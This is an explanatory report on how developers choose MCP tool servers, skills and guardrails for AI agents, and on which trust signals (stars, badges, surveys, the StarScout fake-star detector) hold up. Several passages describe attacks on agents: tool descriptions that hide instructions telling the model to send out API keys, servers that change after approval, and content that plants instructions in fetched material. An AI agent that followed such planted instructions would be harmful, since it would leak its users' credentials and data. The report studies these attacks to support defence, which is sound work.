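# How developers choose agent safety tools, and which trust signals hold up

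## Agents, tool servers, guardrails and the idea of a trust signal

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mailbox search or a database query. Agent developers seldom write every tool themselves. They install software published by strangers, and few of them read the code first. Instead, they rely on trust signals, which are easily seen features that people use to judge a tool they have not inspected. Examples include GitHub stars, download counts, publisher badges, certificates, and good grades from scanners, which are programs that examine a tool's code or descriptions and report suspected risks. Users of package registries, app stores and browser-extension stores relied on such signals years before agents existed, and much of the evidence on how well the signals work comes from those settings.

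A developer at a small company might want an agent to read the support mailbox, sort the messages and draft replies. To give the agent access to the mailbox, the developer looks for a tool server, which is a program that offers tools to an agent. Because anyone can write to the support address and hide instructions for the agent in a message, the developer also wants a guardrail, which is software that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks or flags unsafe ones. Guardrails are one kind of safety tool, along with scanners and the gateways that sit between an agent and its tool servers. The developer finds several tool servers and several guardrails that could work, all by authors they have never heard of.

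Agents usually connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard introduced by the AI company Anthropic for giving agents access to outside tools and data. In July 2026 the project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits, the code libraries used to build servers and the programs that connect to them (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

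Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, describe what happens after a developer picks a server. The developer adds the server to a configuration file, giving a command that starts it on their own machine if it is local, or a web address if it is remote. The host (the application that contains the agent, such as Cursor or Claude Desktop) connects to the server through a component called the client and collects the name, description and parameters of every tool on the server. When the developer makes a request, the host sends the model its standing instructions, the full tool list and the conversation so far. The model picks a tool and fills in the parameters, and the host runs the tool and returns the result to the model.

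Developers find servers in registries, where authors publish or list tools, packages or skills for others to install. Some registries, such as npm and Smithery, host the files. Others, such as mcp.so and Pulse MCP, keep an index that links to code on GitHub or other websites, so the party that controls the listing doesn't control the code. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries of both kinds.

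The developer might also install a skill, which is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for an agent to follow. A mail-sorting skill could contain the company's refund rules and a script that extracts attachments. Under Agent Skills, the open standard for the format, the agent loads only the skill's name and description at start-up. It reads the full instructions when a task matches the description, and runs the scripts if it needs to.

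### What an installed tool can do

According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a local server runs with the same privileges as the client that starts it. Unless confined, it can read the files the developer can read and send them anywhere the machine can reach. The guide gives an example of a start-up command that launches a package and also uploads the developer's private SSH key, the file that lets its owner log in to other machines. The guide requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the whole command and wait for approval. It recommends, but does not require, running the server in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to files and the network.

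A remote server cannot read the developer's disk in this way, but a remote mail server needs a credential for the mailbox, and the mail passes through it. The guardrail has similar access because it must read the messages to check them, so a dishonest safety tool can do as much damage as a dishonest mail tool.

An attacker can also steer the model without malicious code, because the model reads each tool's description as text. *Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool whose description starts normally, then instructs the model to read an API key (a password for a paid service) and send it with the query. The model receives the full description, but the host shows the user a shortened one, so the user approves what looks like a search. A description can also change how the model uses a different, trusted server in the same session. Li and Gao point out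 that the static analysis people run on code does not cover descriptions.

Skills carry the same risk more openly because they consist of instructions. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) acknowledges that a malicious skill can direct the model to send data out. It recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and reading the files of any other skill thoroughly before use. This advice is sound, but it does not explain how a developer can recognise a trusted source.

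Tool descriptions can also help with defence. Shi (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, found that descriptions written with security in mind reduce the exploitation of flaws that let untrusted input reach a dangerous operation.

How much harm a tool can do depends on what other tools the agent has. A March 2026 post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project gives the example of a tool for searching email, which "isn't safe or dangerous on its own". The post discusses what the programmer Simon Willison named the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from instructions that an attacker has planted in an email, so an agent with all three capabilities can end up reading private data and sending it to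 the attacker. The mail agent has the first two once it can open the mailbox, and it gains the third when the developer lets it send its own replies or adds an unrelated server that can post to the web.

The protocol lets authors label their tools. The label "readOnlyHint", for instance, marks a tool that changes nothing, and a client may then skip the confirmation step. But an author can attach the same label to a tool that deletes files. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, clients should therefore distrust such labels unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a label it had no reason to trust. According to the March post, most clients still treat installation itself as the trust signal and make no finer distinctions. Hosts ask for confirmation before each tool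 call by default, but Li and Gao found that popular hosts also offer an automatic mode that skips this step. Safety then depends largely on the developer's choice of what to install.

### Four separate questions

"Can I trust this tool?" bundles together at least four questions, and one signal rarely answers them all.

One question is whether the tool works. For the guardrail, this means catching planted instructions without blocking too much harmless mail. Another is whether the tool is free of exploitable flaws, which depends on the author's care and skill. An honest author can write a mail server that works well but lets an outsider run commands through a badly handled parameter. A third is whether the author is honest, so that the tool does nothing its user would object to. The last is whether the tool will stay as it is, since its author, or someone who has taken over the author's account,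 can change it after people have approved it.

A developer who checks servers only for malice would miss most of the problems Li and Gao found. They built a program to screen the servers they had collected from the index-type registries, and it identified 833 with exploitable vulnerabilities and 18 with suspicious or vulnerable descriptions. These figures depend on what the program could detect, and a suspicious description does not prove bad intent.

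Good performance is also weak evidence of honesty. A dishonest author has good reason to make the mail server work well, because users would uninstall a broken one before it could steal anything. A thousand satisfied users are decent evidence that the search function finds messages, but much weaker evidence about where else the server sends them, because users seldom check.

Permanence is the easiest of the four to overlook, because the other checks cover a tool only as it was on a particular day. Willison noted in April 2025 that some clients showed users a tool's description at first but did not alert them when it changed.

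### When a signal carries information

Inspecting the code would help with several of these questions, but Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) observe in *Social Proof is in the Pudding* that most developers cannot spare the time and skill to do so for every package they adopt. They use economics to explain what happens when people rely on visible cues instead. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) studied an employer who cannot observe applicants' productivity before hiring them and has to go by things such as education. Applicants know this and can choose to acquire the education. Spence asked under what conditions the employer could learn anything about applicants' productivity from their education.

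His example has two kinds of worker, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. Education to level *y* costs the less productive worker *y* and the more productive worker only *y*/2, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. Education that falls short of the threshold or goes beyond it doesn't raise pay, so each worker chooses either zero or exactly *y*\*.

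The less productive worker gets 1 with no education and 2 − *y*\* by meeting the threshold, and so gets no education if *y*\* is above 1. The more productive worker gets 1 with no education and 2 − *y*\*/2 by meeting the threshold, and so meets it if *y*\* is below 2. If *y*\* is between 1 and 2, the two kinds of worker separate completely and the employer's guess is right every time, even though education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example.

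Suppose education costs both kinds of worker the same amount, *y*. Both then compare 1 with 2 − *y*\* and make the same choice. Everybody gets the education if the threshold is below 1, and nobody does if it is above 1, so the employer learns nothing from it in either case. A signal is informative only if it costs more to produce without the quality than with it, which is why Spence's critical assumption is that the cost of the signal must be negatively correlated with the quality.

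The "readOnlyHint" label fails this test because it takes one line of text to add, whatever the tool does. GitHub stars are suspect for the same reason, since vendors sell them. Spence adds in a footnote that a signal can be easier to acquire for people with more of one kind of ability but not for people with more of another, so a signal may help answer one of the four questions and not the others. A hard, independent test of guardrails is much harder to pass with a poor guardrail than with a good one, so a pass is informative about detection. It isn't informative about the author's honesty, because a skilled thief can pass as easily as an equally skilled honest author.

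Mistaken trust is harder to correct in software than in Spence's job market, where employers eventually learn how productive each recruit is and revise any mistaken belief about education. A developer whose mail server quietly copies messages to a stranger may never find out, and so may keep trusting whatever signal led to the choice. Spence's applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for truthful signalling, and an author who publishes a single tool under a new account has just as little reputation to lose.

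Developers can protect themselves to some extent. Shen and colleagues note that developers don't need to know what a fake rating costs, as long as they have come across a few highly rated projects that turned out to be poor. But a high rating may still lead them to judge a project more favourably, even when they doubt the rating.

### What happens when people rely on a measure

A signal that works today may stop working because people use it. The psychologist Donald Campbell observed in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. This is now known as Campbell's law. School test scores were one of his cases, and crime figures are another. *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, Seidman and Couzens's study of police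 statistics under political pressure, quotes an earlier warning by Campbell about "politically motivated changes in record keeping" once records serve as public indicators.

Spence's arithmetic shows why this happens. In his example the reward for meeting the threshold is 1, the difference between the two wages. If the reward is *G* instead, the less productive worker stays away only if *y*\* is greater than *G*, and the more productive one takes part if *y*\* is less than 2*G*. A threshold of 1.5 therefore separates the two kinds of worker when *G* is 1, but not when *G* is 3, because the less productive worker then gains by meeting it too. A registry that starts sorting its listings by some number raises *G* for that number, as does every guide that recommends going by it.

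### Putting a number on a signal

Real signals seldom separate good from bad completely or fail completely. The odds form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, covers the cases in between:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a tool is honest before the developer looks at the signal, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the share of honest tools that carry the signal divided by the share of dishonest tools that carry it.

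Suppose, with invented figures, that a registry lists 1,000 mail servers, of which 950 are honest and 50 are dishonest. The prior odds that a server is honest are 19 to 1. The registry gives a badge to any author who confirms an email address, and 40% of honest authors and 40% of dishonest ones have done so. If a developer considers only servers with the badge, 380 honest servers and 20 dishonest ones remain, and the odds are still 19 to 1. Filtering by the badge shortens the list by more than half, but it doesn't make the developer more likely to choose an honest server, because the likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.40 = 1.

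If only 4% of dishonest authors could get the badge, 380 honest servers and 2 dishonest ones would have it. The likelihood ratio would be 10, and the odds that a server with the badge is honest would be 190 to 1. If dishonest authors wanted the badge more than honest ones did, and 80% of them had it, those odds would fall to 380 to 40, or 9.5 to 1, and the developer would do better to avoid servers with the badge. The developer therefore needs to know how common the badge is among both honest and dishonest tools. Registries are poorly placed to supply the second figure, because they would first have to catch the dishonest tools.

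The difference between odds of 19 to 1 and 190 to 1 that a server is honest matters more as a developer installs more of them. A developer who independently picks twenty servers, each with odds of 19 to 1, has about a 64% chance of installing at least one dishonest server. At 190 to 1, the chance is about 10%.

A signal has a separate likelihood ratio for each of the four questions, so a badge that is no evidence of a tool's honesty may still be some evidence that the tool works. A developer can multiply the ratios for several signals only if the signals are independent among honest tools and also among dishonest ones. A high star count and a place on a trending list that draws on stars are not independent, so multiplying their ratios counts much of the same evidence twice.

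## What developers look at when they choose a tool

Researchers have often asked developers how they choose ordinary software packages, but seldom how they choose tool servers and hardly ever how they choose guardrails. Most of the evidence is self-reported, which is a weak guide to what developers do, since they may not know what swayed them or may describe a more careful process than the one they followed. Only a few studies have watched people choose tools or approve an agent's actions.

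### What developers say about ordinary packages

The figure that three in four developers look at GitHub stars comes from Borges and Valente's *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018). In March 2017, the researchers emailed 4,370 people who had recently starred one of GitHub's 5,000 most-starred projects and asked whether they considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. Of the 777 who answered that question, 73% said yes and 23% said no.

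That sample leans towards yes because everyone in it had just starred a popular project. Respondents could also say yes even if stars had little influence on them. Only 26.5% of those who said yes, or about 19% of all respondents, added that stars influenced them highly. Another 29.3% of those who said yes called stars one factor among several, such as recent activity, documentation and the licence, and about a third gave no detail. One respondent noticed only differences in order of magnitude, such as hundreds of stars versus thousands.

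Larios Vargas, Aniche and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting Third-Party Libraries*, asked about many more factors. They interviewed 16 practitioners from 11 companies, drew up a list of 26 factors, and had 115 developers rate the influence of each one. Dutch, European Union and Australian public research grants paid for part of the work, and two of the five authors worked at the Software Improvement Group, a Dutch consultancy. These are some of the ratings:

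| Factor | High influence | Low or moderate | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity and stability | 62% | 37% | 0% |
| Usability | 55% | 42% | 3% |
| Documentation | 51% | 47% | 1% |
| Licence | 45% | 42% | 11% |
| Active maintenance | 44% | 47% | 7% |
| Security | 39% | 53% | 4% |
| Popularity | 30% | 59% | 10% |
| Experience of other users | 23% | 63% | 9% |
| How well tested it is | 11% | 68% | 18% |

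Popularity ties for eleventh place out of 26 by its share of "high" ratings, but it matters more than that rank suggests because developers consider it early. The interviewees described two stages. They first drew up a list of candidates from what was available, then built a small trial with each. Popularity, maturity, maintenance and the opinions of other users mattered most at the first stage, while performance and security came up more at the second. Developers can therefore reject an unpopular library before they have thought about its security. One interviewee said that checking for vulnerabilities is important, "but I do not check it up-front".

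This order is riskier with a tool server than it may have been with the libraries the interviewees chose. A malicious local server can do damage the first time it runs, so a security check at the trial stage may come too late.

The 26 factors don't include the author's honesty. The interviewees used "security" to mean how often a library has vulnerabilities, and "risk" to mean mainly the time and money at stake, including the chance that the library would disappear. The closest factor to honesty was having a company behind the library, which seven of the 16 took as a sign that they could trust it. They also saw regular releases as a sign that a library was healthy. That makes sense for a developer who wants bugs fixed, but each release can also change the tool after people have approved it.

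In *TrustSECO*, Jansen (2021) interviewed 12 software professionals about why they adopt a package, then asked which of those reasons made them trust it. Nine named documentation as a reason to adopt, but only three named it as a reason to trust. The count fell from eight to two for active maintenance, and from six to none for compatibility. The most common reasons for trust were the number of users (six people) and the community around the package (five). Four people mentioned a company behind the package. Three listed security as a reason to adopt, but nobody offered a clear way to judge it.

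Only two of Jansen's 12 interviewees named GitHub stars as a reason for trust. This is compatible with the 73% that Borges and Valente found, because their question mentioned stars, while Jansen's interviewees had to come up with the factors themselves. People may agree that they look at star counts without considering them a reason for trust. Twelve people are also too few for a reliable ranking. In *How do people decide?*, Tanzil, Uddin and Barcomb (2024) built a model of library selection from 24 other interviews, but still described how developers select libraries as relatively unknown.

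### Relying on other people to check

Jansen's interviewees said they trusted packages with many users because so many people had in effect tested them that someone would find any bug or vulnerability. This protects against a dishonest author only if some of those users look at the code.

In *Trusting code in the wild*, Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) asked Rust developers how often they reviewed a package's code before adding or updating it. They invited 1,995 people who had each worked with at least five others on widely used Rust packages, and 285 replied. Only 24% said they always or often reviewed the code. Many wrote that reviewing everything was too hard, and 44 mentioned skimming the changes. Five thought malicious or vulnerable code was too rare to be worth the effort. Thirty-two said they trusted the projects, community and tools around Rust to keep them safe, although some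 respondents warned that this trust might be misplaced.

If most users of a package assume that others have read the code, far fewer people read the code than use the package. This is another reason a large user base is weak evidence that the author is honest.

The same survey casts doubt on reputation as a signal. Although 51% of respondents said the reputation of a package's contributors always or often affected how carefully they reviewed it, only 29% said they always or often looked at who the contributors were. Hamer and colleagues also showed each respondent ten names, about half of them people the respondent had worked with, according to project records. In 41% of those cases, the respondent had never heard of the person. Some of these links were loose, since two people counted as collaborators if they had edited the same file within 30 days. But even when one had reviewed the other's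 code, the respondent had never heard of the person in 12% of cases.

These were active members of one community. A developer looking for a mail server among thousands of unfamiliar authors will recognise far fewer names and has to rely on something visible on the page. When Hamer and colleagues asked what else affected how careful people were, the most common answer was popularity.

### A mock marketplace with four malicious servers

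Song and colleagues, whose account of hidden instructions in tool descriptions came up earlier, also watched people choose. They built a website that looked like a marketplace for MCP servers and listed 13 of them, with descriptions, source code and set-up instructions. Four were malicious, one for each kind of attack in their paper:

- a server with hidden instructions in its tool description, which posed as a weather service and stole API keys
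- a server whose description made the agent misuse a different, trusted server
- a server that started out harmless and changed after the user had accepted it
- a server with clean code that fetched material from an outside website where an attacker had planted instructions

The researchers recruited the 20 participants through university mailing lists, research institutes and personal referrals. Most were students, researchers or developers. Six had a security role, and 18 already knew something about MCP. The researchers gave everyone a short introduction to agents and told them that the website was a simulation.

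In the first task, participants chose servers for a trip-planning agent. Nobody had told them that some servers were malicious. They picked 3.15 servers on average, and 15 of the 20 participants picked at least one malicious server. One participant explained afterwards, "I focus more on the functional implementation of these servers."

The researchers then revealed that four of the 13 servers were malicious and asked participants to find them. One person found all four, eight found none, and the average was 1.15. Fourteen participants relied mainly on reading the source code, looking for file access, outside connections and deliberately obscured code. Others went by the publisher, the description or the set-up instructions. Three had a language model read the code for them. This turned up suspicious functions in two of the malicious servers, but one of the three reported that the model mistook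 instructions aimed at other servers for an ordinary tool description. Nineteen of the 20 participants had little confidence in their answers.

For the third task, the researchers told participants which four servers were malicious and asked how each attack worked. Nobody explained all four correctly, and only one person explained the server that changed after approval.

In follow-up interviews, at least 14 participants said that a professional appearance (star ratings and "verified" icons, for example) and a platform's security assurances could make them more trusting and less watchful. Sixteen thought platforms should act as gatekeepers. The same researchers had found real marketplaces that would list a server labeled as malicious in its own documentation.

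The 14 participants described their own habits. Song and colleagues didn't compare people who saw a badge with people who didn't, so we can't tell from their study how many choices a badge would change. Measuring that would take an experiment that varies the signal and keeps the tool the same.

### How the choices compare with chance

Fifteen people out of 20 sounds like a poor result, but almost a third of the servers were malicious, so even random choices would have gone wrong often. Suppose someone picks three of the 13 servers at random. There are C(13,3) = 286 possible sets of three, where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Nine servers are harmless, so C(9,3) = 84 of the sets contain no malicious server. The chance of picking at least one is

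1 − 84/286 ≈ 0.71

or 71%. The average of 3.15 picks raises this to 72% at most. Random choice would therefore have caught out about 14 people in 20, against the 15 that Song and colleagues observed. (Their introduction speaks of eight harmless servers, which doesn't fit a total of 13. With eight, the chance would be about 75%.)

Participants were roughly no better than random at avoiding malicious servers, even though they could read the descriptions, code and instructions. This is what one would expect if they chose by function and the malicious servers looked as useful as the others.

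But with only 20 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 51% to 91%, so people like these could do noticeably better than chance, or worse. The task may also have pushed the count up, because a trip planner needs a weather forecast and the server that posed as a weather service was malicious. Participants knew that the website was a simulation and had nothing to lose by choosing badly. The 75% is also not an estimate of how often developers install malicious servers in practice, because real marketplaces are unlikely to have four malicious servers in every 13.

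In the second task, a person who accused four of the 13 servers at random would be right about 4 × 4/13 ≈ 1.23 of them on average, slightly more than the 1.15 that participants got right. The comparison is rough because the paper does not say how many servers each person accused, and someone who accused only two would get fewer right by chance.

Results also varied widely between participants. The six people with a security role found an average of 2.2 malicious servers each, compared with 0.7 for the other 14. One person found all four with four accusations. The probability of doing that by luck is 1 in 715, so that person almost certainly had some skill. Expertise seems to help people who know there is something to find, although one of the six with a security role found no malicious servers.

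### Approval fatigue

A developer who installs a bad server might still stop it later by refusing a tool call when the host asks for confirmation, but only if they read the request. Nine of the 20 participants told Song and colleagues that they stopped examining warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses, and five habitually switched on automatic approval. The participant who had found all four malicious servers was one of the nine, and now tended to "find it troublesome and just approve everything by default". An agent can call dozens of tools within minutes, so even an expert gets tired of answering the requests.

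Larger surveys from 2026 had similar results. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that their agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. These actions include running commands and reading files, and their effects may never show up in the finished code. Agents also ask for permission to install packages, so a developer may encounter the choice of a tool as one more request to approve.

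Respondents who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than respondents who knew of none. Knowing about the danger evidently isn't enough to make people careful, though it is unlikely to make them careless. A simpler explanation is that heavy users hear about more incidents and also face more approval requests.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, without paying any of them. Participants were comfortable with limited, low-risk access but set firmer limits on sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. How closely they checked also depended on time pressure and how much they trusted the agent. The researchers warn designers against treating repeated approval as a settled preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. In that case, a host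 that uses past approvals to decide which requests to stop showing would be relying on approvals the user gave without reading.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared each reviewer's early and late decisions on code changes that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the reviewers put less effort into comments. The rise remained after the researchers controlled for calendar time, and approval of human-written changes fell over the same period, which makes improvement in the agents a less likely explanation. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, though reviewers may also have learned that the agents deserved more trust. The study covered code review, so the size of the effect may not carry over to tool permissions.

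Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done when they came up. The rules that some participants wrote in advance blocked less than approval of each action did.

Approval requests can be too frequent or tell users too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often automatic approval leads to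 harm.

Some developers who turn on automatic approval may still be supervising the agent, by watching the whole task instead of checking each action. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. This kind of supervision can work when an agent edits the wrong file, but it works badly when a tool server leaks a password in its first call, because the interruption comes too late.

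### How companies choose guardrails and tool servers

There is very little direct evidence on how companies choose guardrails. A company might pick from an approved procurement list, buy from an existing supplier, accept whatever its cloud provider bundles in, or ask people at other companies. None of the surveys and interviews described here measured how common each of these is for guardrails.

The closest study is *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Researchers from two Hong Kong universities interviewed 20 practitioners at eight internet and financial companies. The financial companies connected agents only to internal systems, so they largely avoided choosing among strangers' servers, and their staff reported almost no risk from external attack. The internet companies did use outside tools,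 and 80% of the practitioners interviewed there worried about planted instructions and malicious tool calls.

Only about four of the 20 interviewees (20%) reported active defences such as detection of planted instructions. The rest relied mainly on permissions and audit logs, and most teams had just two permission levels, administrator and ordinary user. Many of these companies had apparently not yet considered which guardrail to choose.

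Seventy percent of the participants wanted central registries for tools. They said this would keep them from building the same thing twice, which isn't evidence that they would trust a registry's safety assessments.

Older studies of libraries give some idea of how companies choose tools. Three of Jansen's 12 interviewees, at a bank, a defence ministry and a small firm, followed a formal procedure. The ministry first put new packages in an isolated area, where staff examined them by hand and with automated tools. Eight other interviewees had only informal habits, mainly discussion within the team, and four of those eight stressed the developer's own common sense. One person interviewed by Larios Vargas and colleagues described a security team that inspects new libraries for financial systems. Another considered a library less risky if the company's main framework already included it, which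 resembles preferring the tools a cloud provider bundles. A third said that management sometimes commits to a platform and developers then have to use compatible libraries.

In the follow-up survey, however, only 8% rated management and strategy as highly influential, and only 4% rated other teams that way. By their own account, developers mostly decide for themselves. Guardrails may be different because they are security products, and a security department could well have more say, but nobody has published figures on this.

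For tool servers, better evidence may come from the configuration files where projects list the servers they use. *MCP-Eco* (2026), a public dataset, contains 9,200 entries from these files, each with the command that starts the server and the other servers listed beside it. Its creators suggest using it to find out which servers developers combine and how often they pin an installation to one exact version. The entries record which servers developers installed, but not which signals led them to choose those servers.

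## GitHub stars: what they measure and how fake ones are detected

Most open-source authors keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can star a repository (a project's files and their history) once. The repository's page shows its total number of stars. According to GitHub's *Saving repositories with stars*, starring a repository bookmarks it and shows appreciation to its maintainer, and many of GitHub's rankings depend on the star count. People can star software without installing it or reading its code.

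Borges and Valente asked 791 developers why they had starred a particular repository. Respondents could give several reasons, and 52.5% said they liked the project, 51.1% were bookmarking it, and 36.7% had used it or were using it. Because the question was open-ended, some who used the software may not have mentioned it, but a star clearly doesn't imply use. None of the common reasons involved checking the code for flaws or malicious behavior.

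### How well stars track use

Security researchers often use star counts to choose which software to study. Koch, Klein and Johns tested whether stars reflect how widely software is used in *The Fault in Our Stars* (2024). They compared stars with downloads for 925,978 PHP, Ruby and JavaScript packages, each with at least 1,000 downloads. They used distance correlation, which runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 and also detects relationships that don't follow a straight line. The correlation was 0.47 for PHP, 0.33 for Ruby and only 0.14 for JavaScript.

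Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, so the researchers also looked for software running on real websites. They wrote detection rules for 58 JavaScript libraries, based on evidence such as file names and error messages, and ran them on the front pages of the 100,000 most popular sites. The number of sites where they detected a library had a correlation of 0.61 with its star count and 0.63 with its download count.

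The 0.61 figure probably overstates how closely stars track use. The libraries had to run in a browser and contain something recognisable, which favours large projects. Stars and downloads had a correlation of 0.52 in this sample, compared with 0.14 for JavaScript packages in general. Distance correlation also tends to come out too high in samples this small. Individual libraries could differ widely from the overall pattern. jQuery Migrate had 1,966 stars and appeared on 9,775 sites, while ScrollMagic had 14,632 stars and appeared on 450. Nobody can run the same check on local tool servers, because they run on developers' own machines.

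A package can also display another project's stars, because package authors state which GitHub repository their code comes from and may name the wrong one. Koch and colleagues found a Ruby package with 1,953 downloads that named the repository of React, a JavaScript library with 216,885 stars and no Ruby code. They could not explain the link. Among the JavaScript packages, 33,586 (4.6%) shared a repository with others. This is often innocent, since one repository can hold several packages, but an author can also name a popular project's repository to display its stars without buying any. A developer who sees stars on a registry page should check that the repository contains the package.

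Stars for agent software also follow publicity. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, studied 15 frameworks for building agents. One of them, AutoGPT, gained 111,967 stars in April 2023 as demonstrations spread on social media. By March 2026 it had about 9 code contributors per 1,000 stars, compared with about 41 for LangChain, an older framework. Most users never contribute code, so these ratios don't measure use directly, but they suggest that much of AutoGPT's audience was interested only briefly.

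### Stars and security flaws

TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* compares stars with security problems in 9,695 MCP servers. TrendAI, a brand of the security company Trend Micro, collected the servers' listings from GitHub and three other directories between November 2025 and March 2026. It matched the listings with automated audit results, some of which people had checked.

The audit found security issues in 5,832 servers, or 60%. For 3,573 of them, the only issue was that the server didn't check who was connecting, which TrendAI did not consider alarming on its own. The other 2,259 servers, or 23% of the total, had 4,982 issues between them, including 880 that could let an attacker reach restricted files and 476 that could let an attacker run commands.

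TrendAI then grouped servers by stars: none, 1 to 9, 10 to 49, and 50 or more. The average number of issues per server hardly differed between the groups. In one server with more than 100 stars, tools called Python's "eval" function directly, which let outsiders run their own code.

This is evidence against using stars to avoid flawed servers, but TrendAI describes the groups as made up of servers with security issues. If the averages leave out servers without issues, they can't show whether popular servers are less likely to have any. Popular servers may also contain more code, so the same number of issues could reflect more careful work per line. The total still matters to a developer, who has to install the whole server. TrendAI sells protection for agent traffic and benefits if developers distrust stars. The audit mostly found honest mistakes, so we can learn very little from it about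 whether stars help people avoid dishonest authors.

### The market for stars

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes a black market in stars. Merchants sell them in batches, users agree to star each other's repositories, and some projects offer gifts to people who star them. GitHub forbids all three practices, and the researchers count the resulting stars as fake. Buyers include start-ups that want to impress investors, programmers who want a better-looking CV, and criminals who want people to download malware.

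In July 2024, seven merchants charged $0.10 to $1.62 per GitHub star. Their minimum orders ranged from 20 to 100 stars, and they promised delivery within moments to 30 days. devtake's *Inside GitHub's fake star economy*, a secondary account of an April 2026 investigation, gives a price range of $0.03 to $0.85 per star.

One merchant charged $0.12 per GitHub star in 2024. At that price, the 50 stars that put a server in TrendAI's most popular group would cost $6. The merchant charges the same whether the server is good or bad, so a star count this small fails Spence's test for an informative signal.

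### How StarScout looks for fake stars

Hao He and colleagues built a program called StarScout to search all of GitHub for fake stars. It uses GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events that includes who starred which repository and when. The researchers analysed 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. StarScout looks for two patterns, which they call signatures, and then filters the results.

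The **low-activity signature** picks out throwaway accounts. An account matches if it has starred exactly one repository and taken at most one other action, in the same repository on the same day. A real user who signs up, stars a friend's project and never comes back also matches. StarScout therefore ignores these stars unless a repository has at least 50 of them, a cutoff the researchers chose because merchants often sell at least 50 at a time.

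The **lockstep signature** picks out accounts that a merchant uses repeatedly. Merchants promise delivery by a certain time, so their accounts tend to star one customer's repository after another in short bursts. Let *U* be a group of accounts and *R* a group of repositories, with |*U*| and |*R*| standing for the number in each. The two groups are in lockstep if

|*U*| ≥ *n* and |*R*| ≥ *m*,

and if, for every repository *r* in *R*, there is a set of accounts *U*ᵣ within *U* and a starting time *t*ᵣ such that

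|*U*ᵣ| ≥ *ρn*, and every account in *U*ᵣ starred *r* between *t*ᵣ and *t*ᵣ + Δ*t*.

Here *n* is the minimum number of accounts, *m* is the minimum number of repositories, Δ*t* is the length of the time window, and *ρ* is the fraction of the accounts that must have starred each repository within its window. StarScout uses *n* = 50, *m* = 10, *ρ* = 0.5 and Δ*t* = 30 days, so it looks for at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, where each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.

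A small example shows how this works. Take three accounts (a, b and c) and three repositories (x, y and z), and set *n* = 3, *m* = 3, *ρ* = 0.5 and Δ*t* = 30 days. Since *ρn* is 1.5, each repository needs stars from at least two of the accounts within 30 days. Suppose the accounts gave these stars:

| Account | Repository x | Repository y | Repository z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 March | 10 April | none |
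| b | 20 March | none | 2 June |
| c | none | 28 April | 25 June |

Repository x received two stars 17 days apart, y received two 18 days apart, and z received two 23 days apart. The accounts and repositories are in lockstep, even though no account starred all three and each repository was starred by a different pair of accounts. A merchant therefore can't avoid detection simply by using a different mix of accounts for each customer.

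Suppose account c waited until 25 July to star z. The two stars for z would then be 53 days apart, so z would no longer count. That would leave only two repositories, fewer than *m*, and the test would find no pattern. Sellers can therefore evade the test by delivering stars slowly, although customers may not want to wait.

Three accounts could easily star the same repositories around the same time by chance, but 50 accounts are much less likely to do so across 10 repositories. Checking every combination would take too long, so StarScout uses CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook deployed to find fake Likes. CopyCatch starts from a few repositories and repeatedly adjusts the time window to find the largest group it can. It can miss groups because it doesn't search every possibility.

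The last step, **postprocessing**, separates repositories that probably ran a campaign from those that happened to receive some fake stars. Many very popular projects have a few, and the researchers infer that merchants' accounts star them to look normal. StarScout keeps a repository only if it meets both of these conditions:

- in at least one month, it received more than 50 suspected fake stars, and these made up more than half of its new stars
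- suspected fake stars make up more than 10% of all the stars it has ever received

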